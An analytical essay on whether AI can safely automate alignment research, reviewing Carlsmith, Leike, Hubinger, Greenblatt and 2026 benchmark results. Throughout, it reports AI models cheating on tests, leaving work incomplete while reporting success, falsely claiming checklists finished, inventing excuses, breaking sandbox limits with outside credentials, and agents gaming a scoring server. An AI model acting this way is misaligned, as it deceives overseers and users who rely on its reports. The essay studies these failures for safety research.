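In the website example, people could easily confirm a reported security hole by using it to break in. The commenter who wanted to send tangled programs back thinks this rescues much of Leike's argument, since one AI can search for flaws in another's work and people need only confirm what it finds. He had looked at entries in a contest for innocent-looking code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another commenter asked what happens when the AI stops finding problems. People have no similar way to check a report that there are no flaws.

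Wentworth and the first commenter also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth wrote that if reviewers faced a death sentence for missing an error, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write them either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching each error.

They may be thinking of different uses for the research. Suppose an AI writes 100 reports, of which 20 are flawed, and reviewers catch 16 of the flawed ones without rejecting any sound ones. Of the 84 reports they accept, 80 (about 95%) are sound. That would be a good result in most fields. But if a safety argument depends on 20 of the accepted reports, picked at random, the chance that all 20 are sound is only about one in three.

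### Judging the work and judging the worker

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, published in April 2025, is a much more detailed case for optimism. Carlsmith's goal is an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an alignment MVP, after Leike's description of such a system as a "minimal viable product". People could still supervise its research. He argues that an alignment MVP cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would count as one.

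Carlsmith first assumes that the AI isn't scheming and asks how people could tell whether its research was good. They can examine the output or the process that produced it. Someone judging a string theory textbook could work through its claims, or look into the professors who wrote it and how others reviewed it. Most judgements mix the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective hears a detailed, consistent alibi and believes it partly because the suspect probably couldn't have made it up. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

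Leike's point about human research does not settle whether people can recognise sound AI research. Researchers reading a colleague's paper usually have good reason to believe that the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may have less reason to believe this about an AI, and Carlsmith accepts that they might then have to examine its work more strictly. He also notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose standard the AI should meet.

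People can also learn about the process that produced the research. Suppose they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. Researchers could also train an AI to imitate one trusted expert, or inspect an AI's internal activity for signs of what it is trying to do.

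Leike was more wary of relying on an AI's good behaviour to carry over. In 2022, he wrote that people who mainly relied on this, and stopped evaluating the work itself, would be "flying blind", because they might not notice when the good behaviour stopped carrying over. Carlsmith also wants to examine the work wherever possible, and gives more weight to evidence about the process as the work gets harder to judge.

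### What experiments can settle

Carlsmith is more optimistic about some kinds of alignment research than others, and he sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Evaluation is easiest when one number measures progress, such as how accurately a language model predicts text. Most of science has no single number for whether an experiment was worth doing or what its results mean, but scientists can test an interpretation by using it to predict the result of another experiment, and they can check each other's mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, people have to rely on thinking and arguing.

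By this definition, Einstein's theory of relativity was not conceptual research, although it changed basic concepts, because others could test its predictions. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that Carlsmith underrates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. But Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people judge it, whatever kind of thinking goes into it. The objection still matters for training, because an AI that learns mostly from experimental results might not learn to notice when an experiment measures the wrong thing.

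A lot of alignment research is experimental. Carlsmith's examples include Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained to write insecure code also misbehaved in other ways, and Marks and colleagues (2025), who tested whether auditors could find objectives hidden in a model. People have a good record of judging experimental work in physics and biology. Alignment researchers also have better access to what they study than most scientists. They can rerun a model as often as they like and record everything that happens inside it, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Experiments run at computer speed, and many are cheap, though studying how a model's initial training affects its goals could be expensive.

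The optimistic view is strongest in cases like that of the published lie detectors. Von Klinski and colleagues could expose faults in them because they had access to suitable models and could design new questions, and they did not need to settle what lying is to do so.

Conceptual alignment research includes proposing methods that nobody can test yet, working out how future systems might become dangerous, and writing overall safety assessments. Carlsmith concedes that people have a weak record of judging such work. Philosophers and political thinkers have long disagreed about many of the same questions. They agree somewhat more about which arguments are good than about which conclusions are true, and this might be enough to train an AI to argue as well as the best of them. Carlsmith still thinks the remaining disagreement is a reason for pessimism.

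Carlsmith assumes that building a safe superintelligence will require much more conceptual research. For an alignment MVP, he is cautiously optimistic that the kinds of experiments researchers already do will provide most of what is needed. Some people argue that superintelligence demands a deeper understanding than experiments can give. Carlsmith replies by asking how much untestable theory went into learning to build rockets and nuclear reactors. The comparison suggests that testable theories can take engineers a long way, though rocket engineers could learn from rockets that blew up.

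### Using testable research to check the rest

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. Some of his proposed experiments resemble those that Bowkis and colleagues suggest. For example, physicists who could not judge string theory well themselves would try to reproduce recent results with the help of an AI that was not trained on them.

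Carlsmith suggests similar experiments for subjects closer to conceptual alignment research:

- Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find readers who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those readers spot them.
- They could train a model only on text from before a certain date and see how well it forecasts what happened afterwards.
- They could build a simple simulated society, ask an AI what will happen to it, and run the simulation to find out.

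An automated researcher could run a huge number of these experiments and think of new ones. It could also study how AI systems behave across a wide range of situations and improve the tools for looking inside them. Using an AI that is good at experiments to build one that is good at concepts is not circular. Carlsmith compares it to building an AI physicist, which doesn't necessarily require its developers to do much physics first.

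It is difficult to generalise from the test cases to the real ones. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are harder to run in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, where there are fewer agreed answers. Experimenters can also plant only mistakes they already understand. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about mistakes that the whole field shares, and a method that is good at catching planted mistakes could still be bad at catching these.

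### Help from other fields

Developers of more capable AI also need to tell good research from bad. Their coding agents cheat on tests, and an AI that flatters a company's managers could lead them into a failed training run. Carlsmith points out that these problems can be expected to slow work on AI capabilities as well as safety until somebody solves them. He takes some comfort from this, because it gives companies a strong commercial reason to solve them.

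The same is true outside AI. A company that wants AI to help cure cancer has to know which experiments are worth running. Carlsmith expects people to put a lot of effort into automating biology and other sciences, and thinks experimental alignment research is about as hard to evaluate. If so, methods that work in those fields would plausibly work for much of alignment research too.

He finds this only partly reassuring. Mistakes in these other fields are usually easier to recover from, and the help might come too late, because AI companies may automate their own research long before they turn to biology. AI may also become good at vague tasks only by becoming much more capable in general, which would increase the risk of scheming. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields, but concedes that its value is much harder to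 verify.

Replying to a commenter on his essay, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He worries about the least cautious developers and thinks that laws and norms restraining AI development will probably have to play a part.

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, under three conditions. People must find adequate ways to evaluate the research, above all the part they cannot test by experiment or check formally. They must either prevent scheming or get safe, high-quality research out of an AI that might be scheming. And they must provide enough time, data, computing power and staff. Data could be a particular problem, because alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work to train on. He considers failure on any of the three conditions worryingly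 plausible, but finds the alternatives, such as a long global pause, no more reassuring.

### How long direct checking will work

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that current models were "still safely in the regime" where people could understand the models' actions by reviewing them directly. Reviewers needed AI help with some long transcripts, but he attributed this to how much the models had done and thought people could still understand all of it.

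Hubinger was writing about how models behave, which is not quite the same as whether their research is right. A reviewer might follow every step of a study and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Models have also become far more capable since then, and he expected direct review to fail eventually, once systems smarter than their reviewers do things too complex to follow and make mistakes too subtle to catch.

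He supports using AI to do alignment research before that happens, but gives reasons why people should keep working on the hardest problems themselves. Automation will probably be gradual, so alignment research may still need a lot of human work when those problems arrive. Developers may have to solve some of them just to make the automated researcher trustworthy. People who have never worked on a problem will struggle to tell an AI what to do about it or to judge its attempts. Finally, if developers are racing each other, they may have too little time at the end to leave everything to the AI.

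Leike was still optimistic in January 2026, when he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", although several earlier models had cheated on tests or lied a great deal. The same post reported that Anthropic had made little progress on overseeing hard fuzzy tasks. Leike had originally argued that people could use AI help to evaluate harder and harder work, so this is a problem for his plan even if the models are behaving better.

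### Answers that come late or never

Some work becomes easier to check over time. Readers may not be able to judge a strategy memo today, but in six months they can see whether its predictions came true. Code that looked fine may fail once customers use it. Developers can score such work later and use the scores to train the next model. They can also compare how confident an AI was with how often it was right.

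Experts may disagree for years about other questions, such as whether a research programme is promising or whether a concept makes sense. Even an obvious outcome may not show who was right. Wentworth imagines a product that needs 100 workers to do their parts correctly. It fails at launch, and the worker who built one backup connector still can't tell whether that part was good, because finding the cause would be a large and expensive project of its own.

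A question can move from one group to the other over time. Carlsmith observes that for years researchers could discuss deceptive AI only in theory, but they can now test some of those ideas on real models. Releasing AI in small steps also helps. Leike told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that developers can improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. A developer that wrote down what it expected from each model could later check how good its last few safety assessments had been.

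That record would be about weaker models, but the developer has to assess the next model before deploying it. Carlsmith accepts that combining the evidence about an alignment MVP would be partly conceptual work, and hopes that people can do it without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in this step, and waiting to see who is right would mean deploying the system first.

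## The view that the flaws come from training and can be trained away

Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, mostly asks whether people can catch flawed research, but developers could also try to prevent it. Some people think AI assistants produce polished but unsound work because their training rewards it, and that the remedy is to change what training rewards. Few hold this view without reservations. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research blames training for most of the bad work he has seen and thinks developers will probably fix much of it soon, but he doubts they will fix it in the hardest parts of safety research.

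### Rewarding what a grader approves

After a language model learns to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training reinforces the habits that led to high scores. The grader may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model. As Bowkis and colleagues argued about research papers, training cannot remove errors that the grader misses. One reader also pointed out in the comments on Redwood Research's post that convincing rubbish takes less effort than sound work, so the model will tend to learn to produce it.

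A calculation with invented numbers shows when bluffing pays. Suppose a model can solve 30% of its training tasks, and the grader approves 90% of correct solutions. When the model fails, it can admit this, which the grader approves 10% of the time, or write up the failure as a success, which the grader approves 60% of the time. A model that always admits failure wins approval for 34% of its attempts:

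0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34.

A model that always bluffs wins approval for 69%:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69.

Both models solve the same number of tasks, but training will push towards bluffing. The gain from bluffing is the share of tasks the model fails, 0.7, times the extra approval for a bluff, 0.5. Developers can remove the incentive by catching more bluffs or rewarding admissions of failure, until an admission scores better than a bluff. The incentive also shrinks as the model improves. If it could solve 95% of the tasks, bluffing would add only 2.5 percentage points. Bluffing should therefore be most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and a more capable model's bluffs should occur on harder tasks.

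One commenter built a small example in which a model plays a word game and another AI grades its answers. Each pair of words has to appear in a common phrase. During training, the model learned to insist that its phrases were very common even when they weren't. It usually didn't mention this in its written reasoning, so someone who read the reasoning would not have found it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. RLHF is a standard training method that rewards answers people are likely to approve. The models answered questions about a long text and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Wen and colleagues compared these verdicts with the known correct answers, for models before and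 after the training.

The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading task and 18% on the programming task. The trained models still wrote faulty programs, but the programs passed every test the judges devised, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Nobody had set out to train a misleading model, and a method for detecting models deliberately trained to mislead did not work on these models.

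The models in that experiment were far weaker than today's, and the judges had only ten minutes, so they would have caught less than a reviewer with an afternoon. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can have this effect, but it is not a reliable measure of how large the effect is now.

More recently, Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to please its grader. This is hard to test because a model can have other reasons for doing what its grader prefers. If researchers convince a model that its grader prefers a certain compact way of writing loops in code, and the model starts to write loops that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants such loops too. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model on invented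 documents that presented as fact that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. They then observed whose wishes the model followed.

When the method was applied to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run, the later versions sided more with the grader. This supports the claim that the flaws come from training. But the run included no safety training, so the result doesn't establish whether developers can remove the tendency afterwards.

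### Proofs of false theorems

Sycophancy can arise in the same way if the people who grade answers prefer to hear that they are right. *BrokenMath* (2025) measured it in mathematics, where a claim is true or false whatever the user hopes. The researchers had a language model turn advanced competition theorems into plausible but false versions, and an expert checked the changes. They then asked various models to prove the false theorems. A sycophantic answer would offer a convincing proof instead of pointing out the error.

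GPT-5, which did best, gave sycophantic answers 29% of the time. Different prompts and further training substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it. Some of these failures may not have been sycophancy, because a model can fail to detect that a theorem is false. That should happen less often now that AI is far better at mathematics.

Later models have improved unevenly. The Decoder reported that, under pressure from users or instructions to contradict its own assessment, Claude Opus 4.7 was more honest than Opus 4.6 but gave way more easily than Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. On questions that rested on made-up facts, Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.6. Many people don't trust an AI to criticise their work honestly. According to one commenter, they tell it that some moron wrote the work and ask for brutal criticism.

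### Long projects with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Greenblatt wrote his account in April 2026, after months of giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large research and programming projects. Many of the projects were hard to check, and he often left the agents running unsupervised for a long time. He thinks these problems are much less common in ordinary programming where a person is closely involved.

One project was to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that "B is A". Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts of the work without saying so in its report. In another project, Greenblatt asked it to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one operation wait without holding up the others, and to make the program interruptible. It wrote new versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. It also didn't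 make the program interruptible or do the testing. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its summary, Opus 4.5 called this an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility.

He also had agents build a set of questions that each took several steps to answer. The first version gave away the answer to an intermediate step. When he asked to see some of the data, the AI showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. It identified the flaw at once when he asked whether anything was wrong. Another time, he had a model combine several solutions to a problem that was scored numerically. One solution got its high score by blatant cheating. The model had detected this but didn't tell him until he asked, after he had wasted time having it merge and tune the solutions.

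Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously deliberate lie, and they usually admitted that work was incomplete if he asked. Getting them to finish it was much harder. He wrote a checklist for them to complete before stopping, but they skipped steps or falsely claimed to be short of time. He then set up the software so that an agent could stop only after printing a statement that it had completed the whole checklist, and agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false. He eventually found a combination of instructions and outside checks that mostly worked, but it made everything slower and more bloated. It included AI reviewers, and the agents' write-ups sometimes fooled them too.

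One commenter with similar trouble wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a program and then called the failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking whether the test had failed before.

Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to the newer model being able to take in about five times as much text at once. He also saw it cheat more than Opus 4.5, and on some kinds of task it cheated well over half the time. But he had started giving it harder tasks with no clear automatic score, where cheating is more likely, so he couldn't tell how much the model itself had changed.

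### Greenblatt's explanation

Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, a learned tendency to make work look successful at the expense of other aims. He attributes it to an assortment of habits that scored well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning, rather than to a plan the models are following. The parts of a task that Opus 4.5 skipped were typically ones where it was likely to fail and that a program could not easily check. He guesses that graders in training penalised visible failures but overlooked omissions. The habit of stopping early could have a similar origin if training penalised long answers or attempts that ran out of room.

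He is inferring this from how the models behave, and he accepts that some of the failures could be plain mistakes that a more capable model would not make. But the explanation does fit another case. A commenter who runs a software security company had trouble with AI reporting useless findings when it could not find a real flaw in a customer's code. For instance, it might correctly warn that a page loads a script from Google Analytics, so anyone who broke into Google Analytics could reach the customer's users. The company gets better work when it makes each job resemble those the model probably saw in training and gives the model the impression that someone will check everything.

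Greenblatt also noticed that the models seemed to put very little effort into writing and conceptual tasks that are very hard to check. He suspects this has a partly separate cause. If so, better grading of the tasks developers already train on may not fix it.

### Why safety research may suffer more

Early in 2026, Greenblatt thought these faults hurt safety research only slightly more than research on making AI more capable. He expects the gap to grow because AI companies will first fix the faults that get in the way of their own work. A company could collect good training data for the tasks its capabilities researchers need, or build its research around numbers that are easy to check, but neither would do much for safety questions on which experts disagree. Better ways of grading tasks on which experts mostly agree would help with only part of safety research. The best outcome would be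 training methods that make good habits carry over to all kinds of work, which Greenblatt thinks would solve most or all of the problem as long as the AI is not scheming.

A commenter who summarised the argument said, much as Wentworth did about household goods, that companies have little commercial reason to remove faults their customers don't notice. But the commenter thought the market might still exert some pressure, because someone who switched to a better model might find that all their apps had become more pleasant to use, even if they couldn't say why.

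Greenblatt sees another problem for safety. A model that doesn't use its full ability has to be more capable to be equally useful, and the danger from a scheming model depends mostly on how capable it is. Safety researchers would then face the risks of a powerful model while getting only the help of a weaker one. He also expects that people will have to hand nearly all safety work to AI soon after it becomes capable enough. That work includes assessing each new generation of models, which is the kind of task he finds current models worst at.

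His forecasts differ for ordinary work and work that is very hard to check. In April 2026, he thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he had described would be greatly reduced, or at least would no longer be one of the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. But he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist in work where experts often disagree, programs can't check the result, and checking may not be much easier than doing the work.

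The forecasts are about tasks as difficult for the AI systems of April 2027 as his projects were for Opus 4.6. A fixed test gets easier for newer models, which makes them less likely to bluff on it. Lower rates of bluffing on old tests are therefore only partial evidence that he was right.

### Replies from AI companies

An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" replied in the comments on Redwood Research's post. The employee agreed that the faults were real and, after reading Greenblatt's examples, raised their estimate of how common the faults were. But the employee saw no sign that current models strategically seek power, subvert their training or systematically cover up their mistakes. A few years earlier, many researchers had feared that models this capable would do so. Faults that come from learned habits are easier to detect and measure, and their main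 effect so far is to make AI less useful. Still, the employee did not consider current models aligned enough to automate alignment research.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but he had wrongly expected companies not to release models that obviously cheat, because he thought the habit would be fairly easy to remove. He had also expected a little training against such behaviour to carry over well to new situations. He now thinks the technical problem is easier than he used to believe, but that companies are handling it worse.

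Another commenter pointed to an incident with Mythos Preview that Anthropic had published. The model had never started a piece of work, and when the user asked why it was taking so long, it invented technical details and said that checking would cause more delay. The employee answered that such examples came from various stages of training, and that early versions often have faults that the released version lacks. The employee thought it very unlikely that the model had merely learned to hide its mistakes better.

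There is also some evidence that developers are correcting the faults. One commenter had heard from a company that builds training tasks for Anthropic that Anthropic had issued new rules to prevent some of this behaviour at least a month before Greenblatt published his post. Opus 4.7 came out a few days after the post, and the commenter found it less likely to do only part of a task. Another commenter, who agreed that current models are not scheming, also saw progress but thought it was slower than the growth in high-stakes uses such as alignment research.

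Another commenter observed that employees of large organisations oversell their work for much the same reasons as the models, since looking competent gets people hired and promoted. Changing an AI's behaviour might be much easier than changing an organisation's. But someone else replied that managers can punish only the dishonesty they discover, so staff may learn either to be honest or to avoid getting caught. Developers who train a model against the bluffs they detect likewise cannot be sure which it will learn.

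### A model that tries hard and is still wrong

Even if developers succeed in training an AI to do its best and report its doubts, it may be unable to solve hard alignment problems. One commenter thought this inability could be the more serious danger, because users can already see when a model skips work or exaggerates. A difficult argument containing honest mistakes might convince both the AI and its readers.

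Better incentives can only get a model to admit errors that it can recognise. Greenblatt's experiences suggest that asking the model directly is a rough test of whether it can. When he asked whether the question set had any problems, the AI named the flaw immediately, so it could recognise it. If a model asked the same question still finds nothing wrong with flawed work, changing how training rewards honesty won't be enough.

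Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has uneven abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the underlying model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But results were mixed in an exercise quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), where teams used the model to work on difficult research scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it, and it was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data. But Anthropic's report also describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", as with earlier models. For example, the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was.

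Graders find fuzzy judgements like these hard to score. The failures could come from poor training or from a lack of ability. The report also calls the model poorly calibrated about novelty, meaning its confidence was a bad guide to whether an idea was new. Asking such a model whether it is sure would not help much.

### The record since spring 2026

Recent measurements are much less informative about fuzzy research tasks than about faults that are easy to count, where they mostly support the view, although progress has been uneven. One such fault is cheating on impossible coding tasks, which Anthropic tested with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives the rates for that model and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 gives the others.

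| Model | Cheating with no special instruction | Cheating when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, consistent with 40 attempts per condition. With samples that small, the lower rate for Mythos Preview in the first column could easily be chance, but the fall from 37.5% to 12.5% between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 probably isn't. Opus 4.7 cheated as readily as its predecessors by default but was much better at obeying instructions not to cheat. That improvement helps only researchers who think to forbid the shortcut.

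Mythos Preview also cheated less often than Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen (13.3% compared with 24%). With an instruction not to cheat, Mythos Preview's rate fell to 3.8%, while Opus 4.6's rose to 31.6%.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5 were mixed. The safety lab Apollo Research found that the model falsely claimed success on an impossible task 29% of the time, well above the rate for an earlier GPT model. Yet OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual factual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, noted that this test used conversations in which users had flagged errors, which gives any new model a small advantage. GPT-5.5 also makes more claims per answer, so it has more chances to get something wrong.

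The largest reported improvement is in how honestly models summarise code. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic found dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time with Claude Fable 5, released in June, and 65.2% of the time with the older Sonnet 4.6. This kind of overselling was one of Greenblatt's main complaints. Fable 5 is also a much more capable model, so better training for honesty may not explain the whole difference.

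Later models are less likely to cross boundaries to finish a task. Anthropic tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most had no solution inside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5.

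A drop from 39% to 3.1% in five months suggests that developers can reduce a specific fault quickly once they measure it. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 suspected that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to situations that look like tests. Even if the models do respect boundaries better in real use, that would not show that they judge evidence better.

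The results on guessing are more mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models difficult factual questions. Among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

| Developer | Guessing rate in spring 2026 | Guessing rate in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86% (GPT-5.5) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
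| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 50% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google | 50% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon), 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences between them mean little. A higher rate of guessing also doesn't always mean more wrong answers. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 60 correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest gets 20 wrong. One that answers 80 correctly and guesses wrong on three quarters of the rest gets 15 wrong. But the second model is less reliable at admitting when it lacks an answer.

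One commenter on Greenblatt's post had suspected from earlier results that extra reinforcement learning was making models less willing to admit ignorance. Google's figures show that a new generation of models doesn't necessarily guess more, while Anthropic's show that greater capability doesn't guarantee improvement. A developer can penalise a wrong answer to a factual question more heavily than an admission of ignorance because factual questions have answer keys, which safety assessments lack.

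## Can an automatic score stand in for the human judge?

If flawed research gets through because reviewers misjudge it, researchers could try to avoid relying on reviewers' judgment. Some research problems are outcome-gradable, meaning an automatic score measures how well a method works. Anyone can then choose between two methods by comparing their scores, without following the reasoning behind either. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran two large experiments in which Claude agents worked on problems of this kind.

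### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. Researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to represent the people and one about eight times its size to represent the AI.

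In the main task, a model reads two replies to the same chat message and predicts which one people preferred. The weak teacher labels many such pairs, some of them wrongly, and the strong student trains on those labels. A student that copies its teacher faithfully will learn the mistakes too. A good method draws on the student's extensive earlier training to keep it from repeating them.

Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

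PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% after learning from the teacher has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so its PGR is 0.25. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

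Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000. With the invented accuracies above, the student's accuracy would be 64.6% at the researchers' PGR and 79.4% at the agents'.

The contest favored the agents, which started with the code for the human-tuned methods and had far more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours. The post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. That may be true, but few teams could afford to run that many, whereas an agent cost about $22 an hour.

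Many of the winning ideas were simple. One, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the examples where the teacher was most confident and then, more gently, on all of them. Another reached 0.93 partly by looking for a pattern in the student's internal activity that marked the better reply. It gave more weight to examples where that pattern matched the teacher's choice, and it rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the order of the two replies was swapped.

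Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying these ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. This fits an argument by Leike, a coauthor, that evaluating research is easier than producing it. But they don't say how many hours either would take, and the score had already shown which ideas were worth reading. They also expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that people find hard to verify, and they suggest training agents to make their work easier to follow.

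### Shortcuts that nobody predicted

The agents never had direct access to the correct answers. They sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a score. They still found ways to score well without solving the problem.

In one task, the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct. An agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others learned to recognise which model had written a program and which models were usually right. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best, or used small changes in the returned score to work out individual answers.

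The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they blocked one shortcut, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

Running a program is normally an excellent way to find out whether it works. It counts as cheating here only because the exercise represents situations where nobody can run such a test, and the agents were supposed to learn how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. Someone who understood that purpose had to examine how the agents got their scores, because the PGR formula doesn't reflect it.

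A common safeguard is to test a method on harder or slightly different problems, in the hope that shortcuts will stop working there. Wen and colleagues did this for mathematics and programming, but the shortcuts still worked. They had more confidence in the chat task, which was harder to cheat on, so they used it for the main experiment and kept the other subjects to test whether the resulting ideas carried over.

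### Other subjects and a larger model

The methods from the chat task carried over unevenly to mathematics and programming. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

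Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic sells, using the company's own training system. The idea had a PGR of 0.78 in the chat experiment, but it improved Sonnet 4's result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. They tested a single idea and used only one simple method to get the model's preferences, so the test may have understated what the idea can do. Still, the score from the chat experiment was a poor guide to the result on Sonnet 4.

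The experiment is strong evidence that agents can improve a score quickly and cheaply, and that some of the improvement is real. It is much weaker evidence about alignment research in general. Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success.

Anthropic hopes to extend this approach to fuzzier tasks. If agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, developers could use them to train agents on tasks that people judge poorly, such as planning a research project. But calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to measure the student and to find the ceiling. In the situation the experiment imitates, where people supervise something smarter than themselves, nobody has those answers, so developers would again have to rely on generalisation.

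### Ten measurable failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a task closer to everyday safety work. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

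Chen and colleagues measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. For example, if a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. They combined the scores using the geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the scores. Scores of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%, and a zero on any benchmark makes the combined score zero. An agent therefore can't do well by mastering the easy benchmarks and neglecting a hard one.

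| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
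| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
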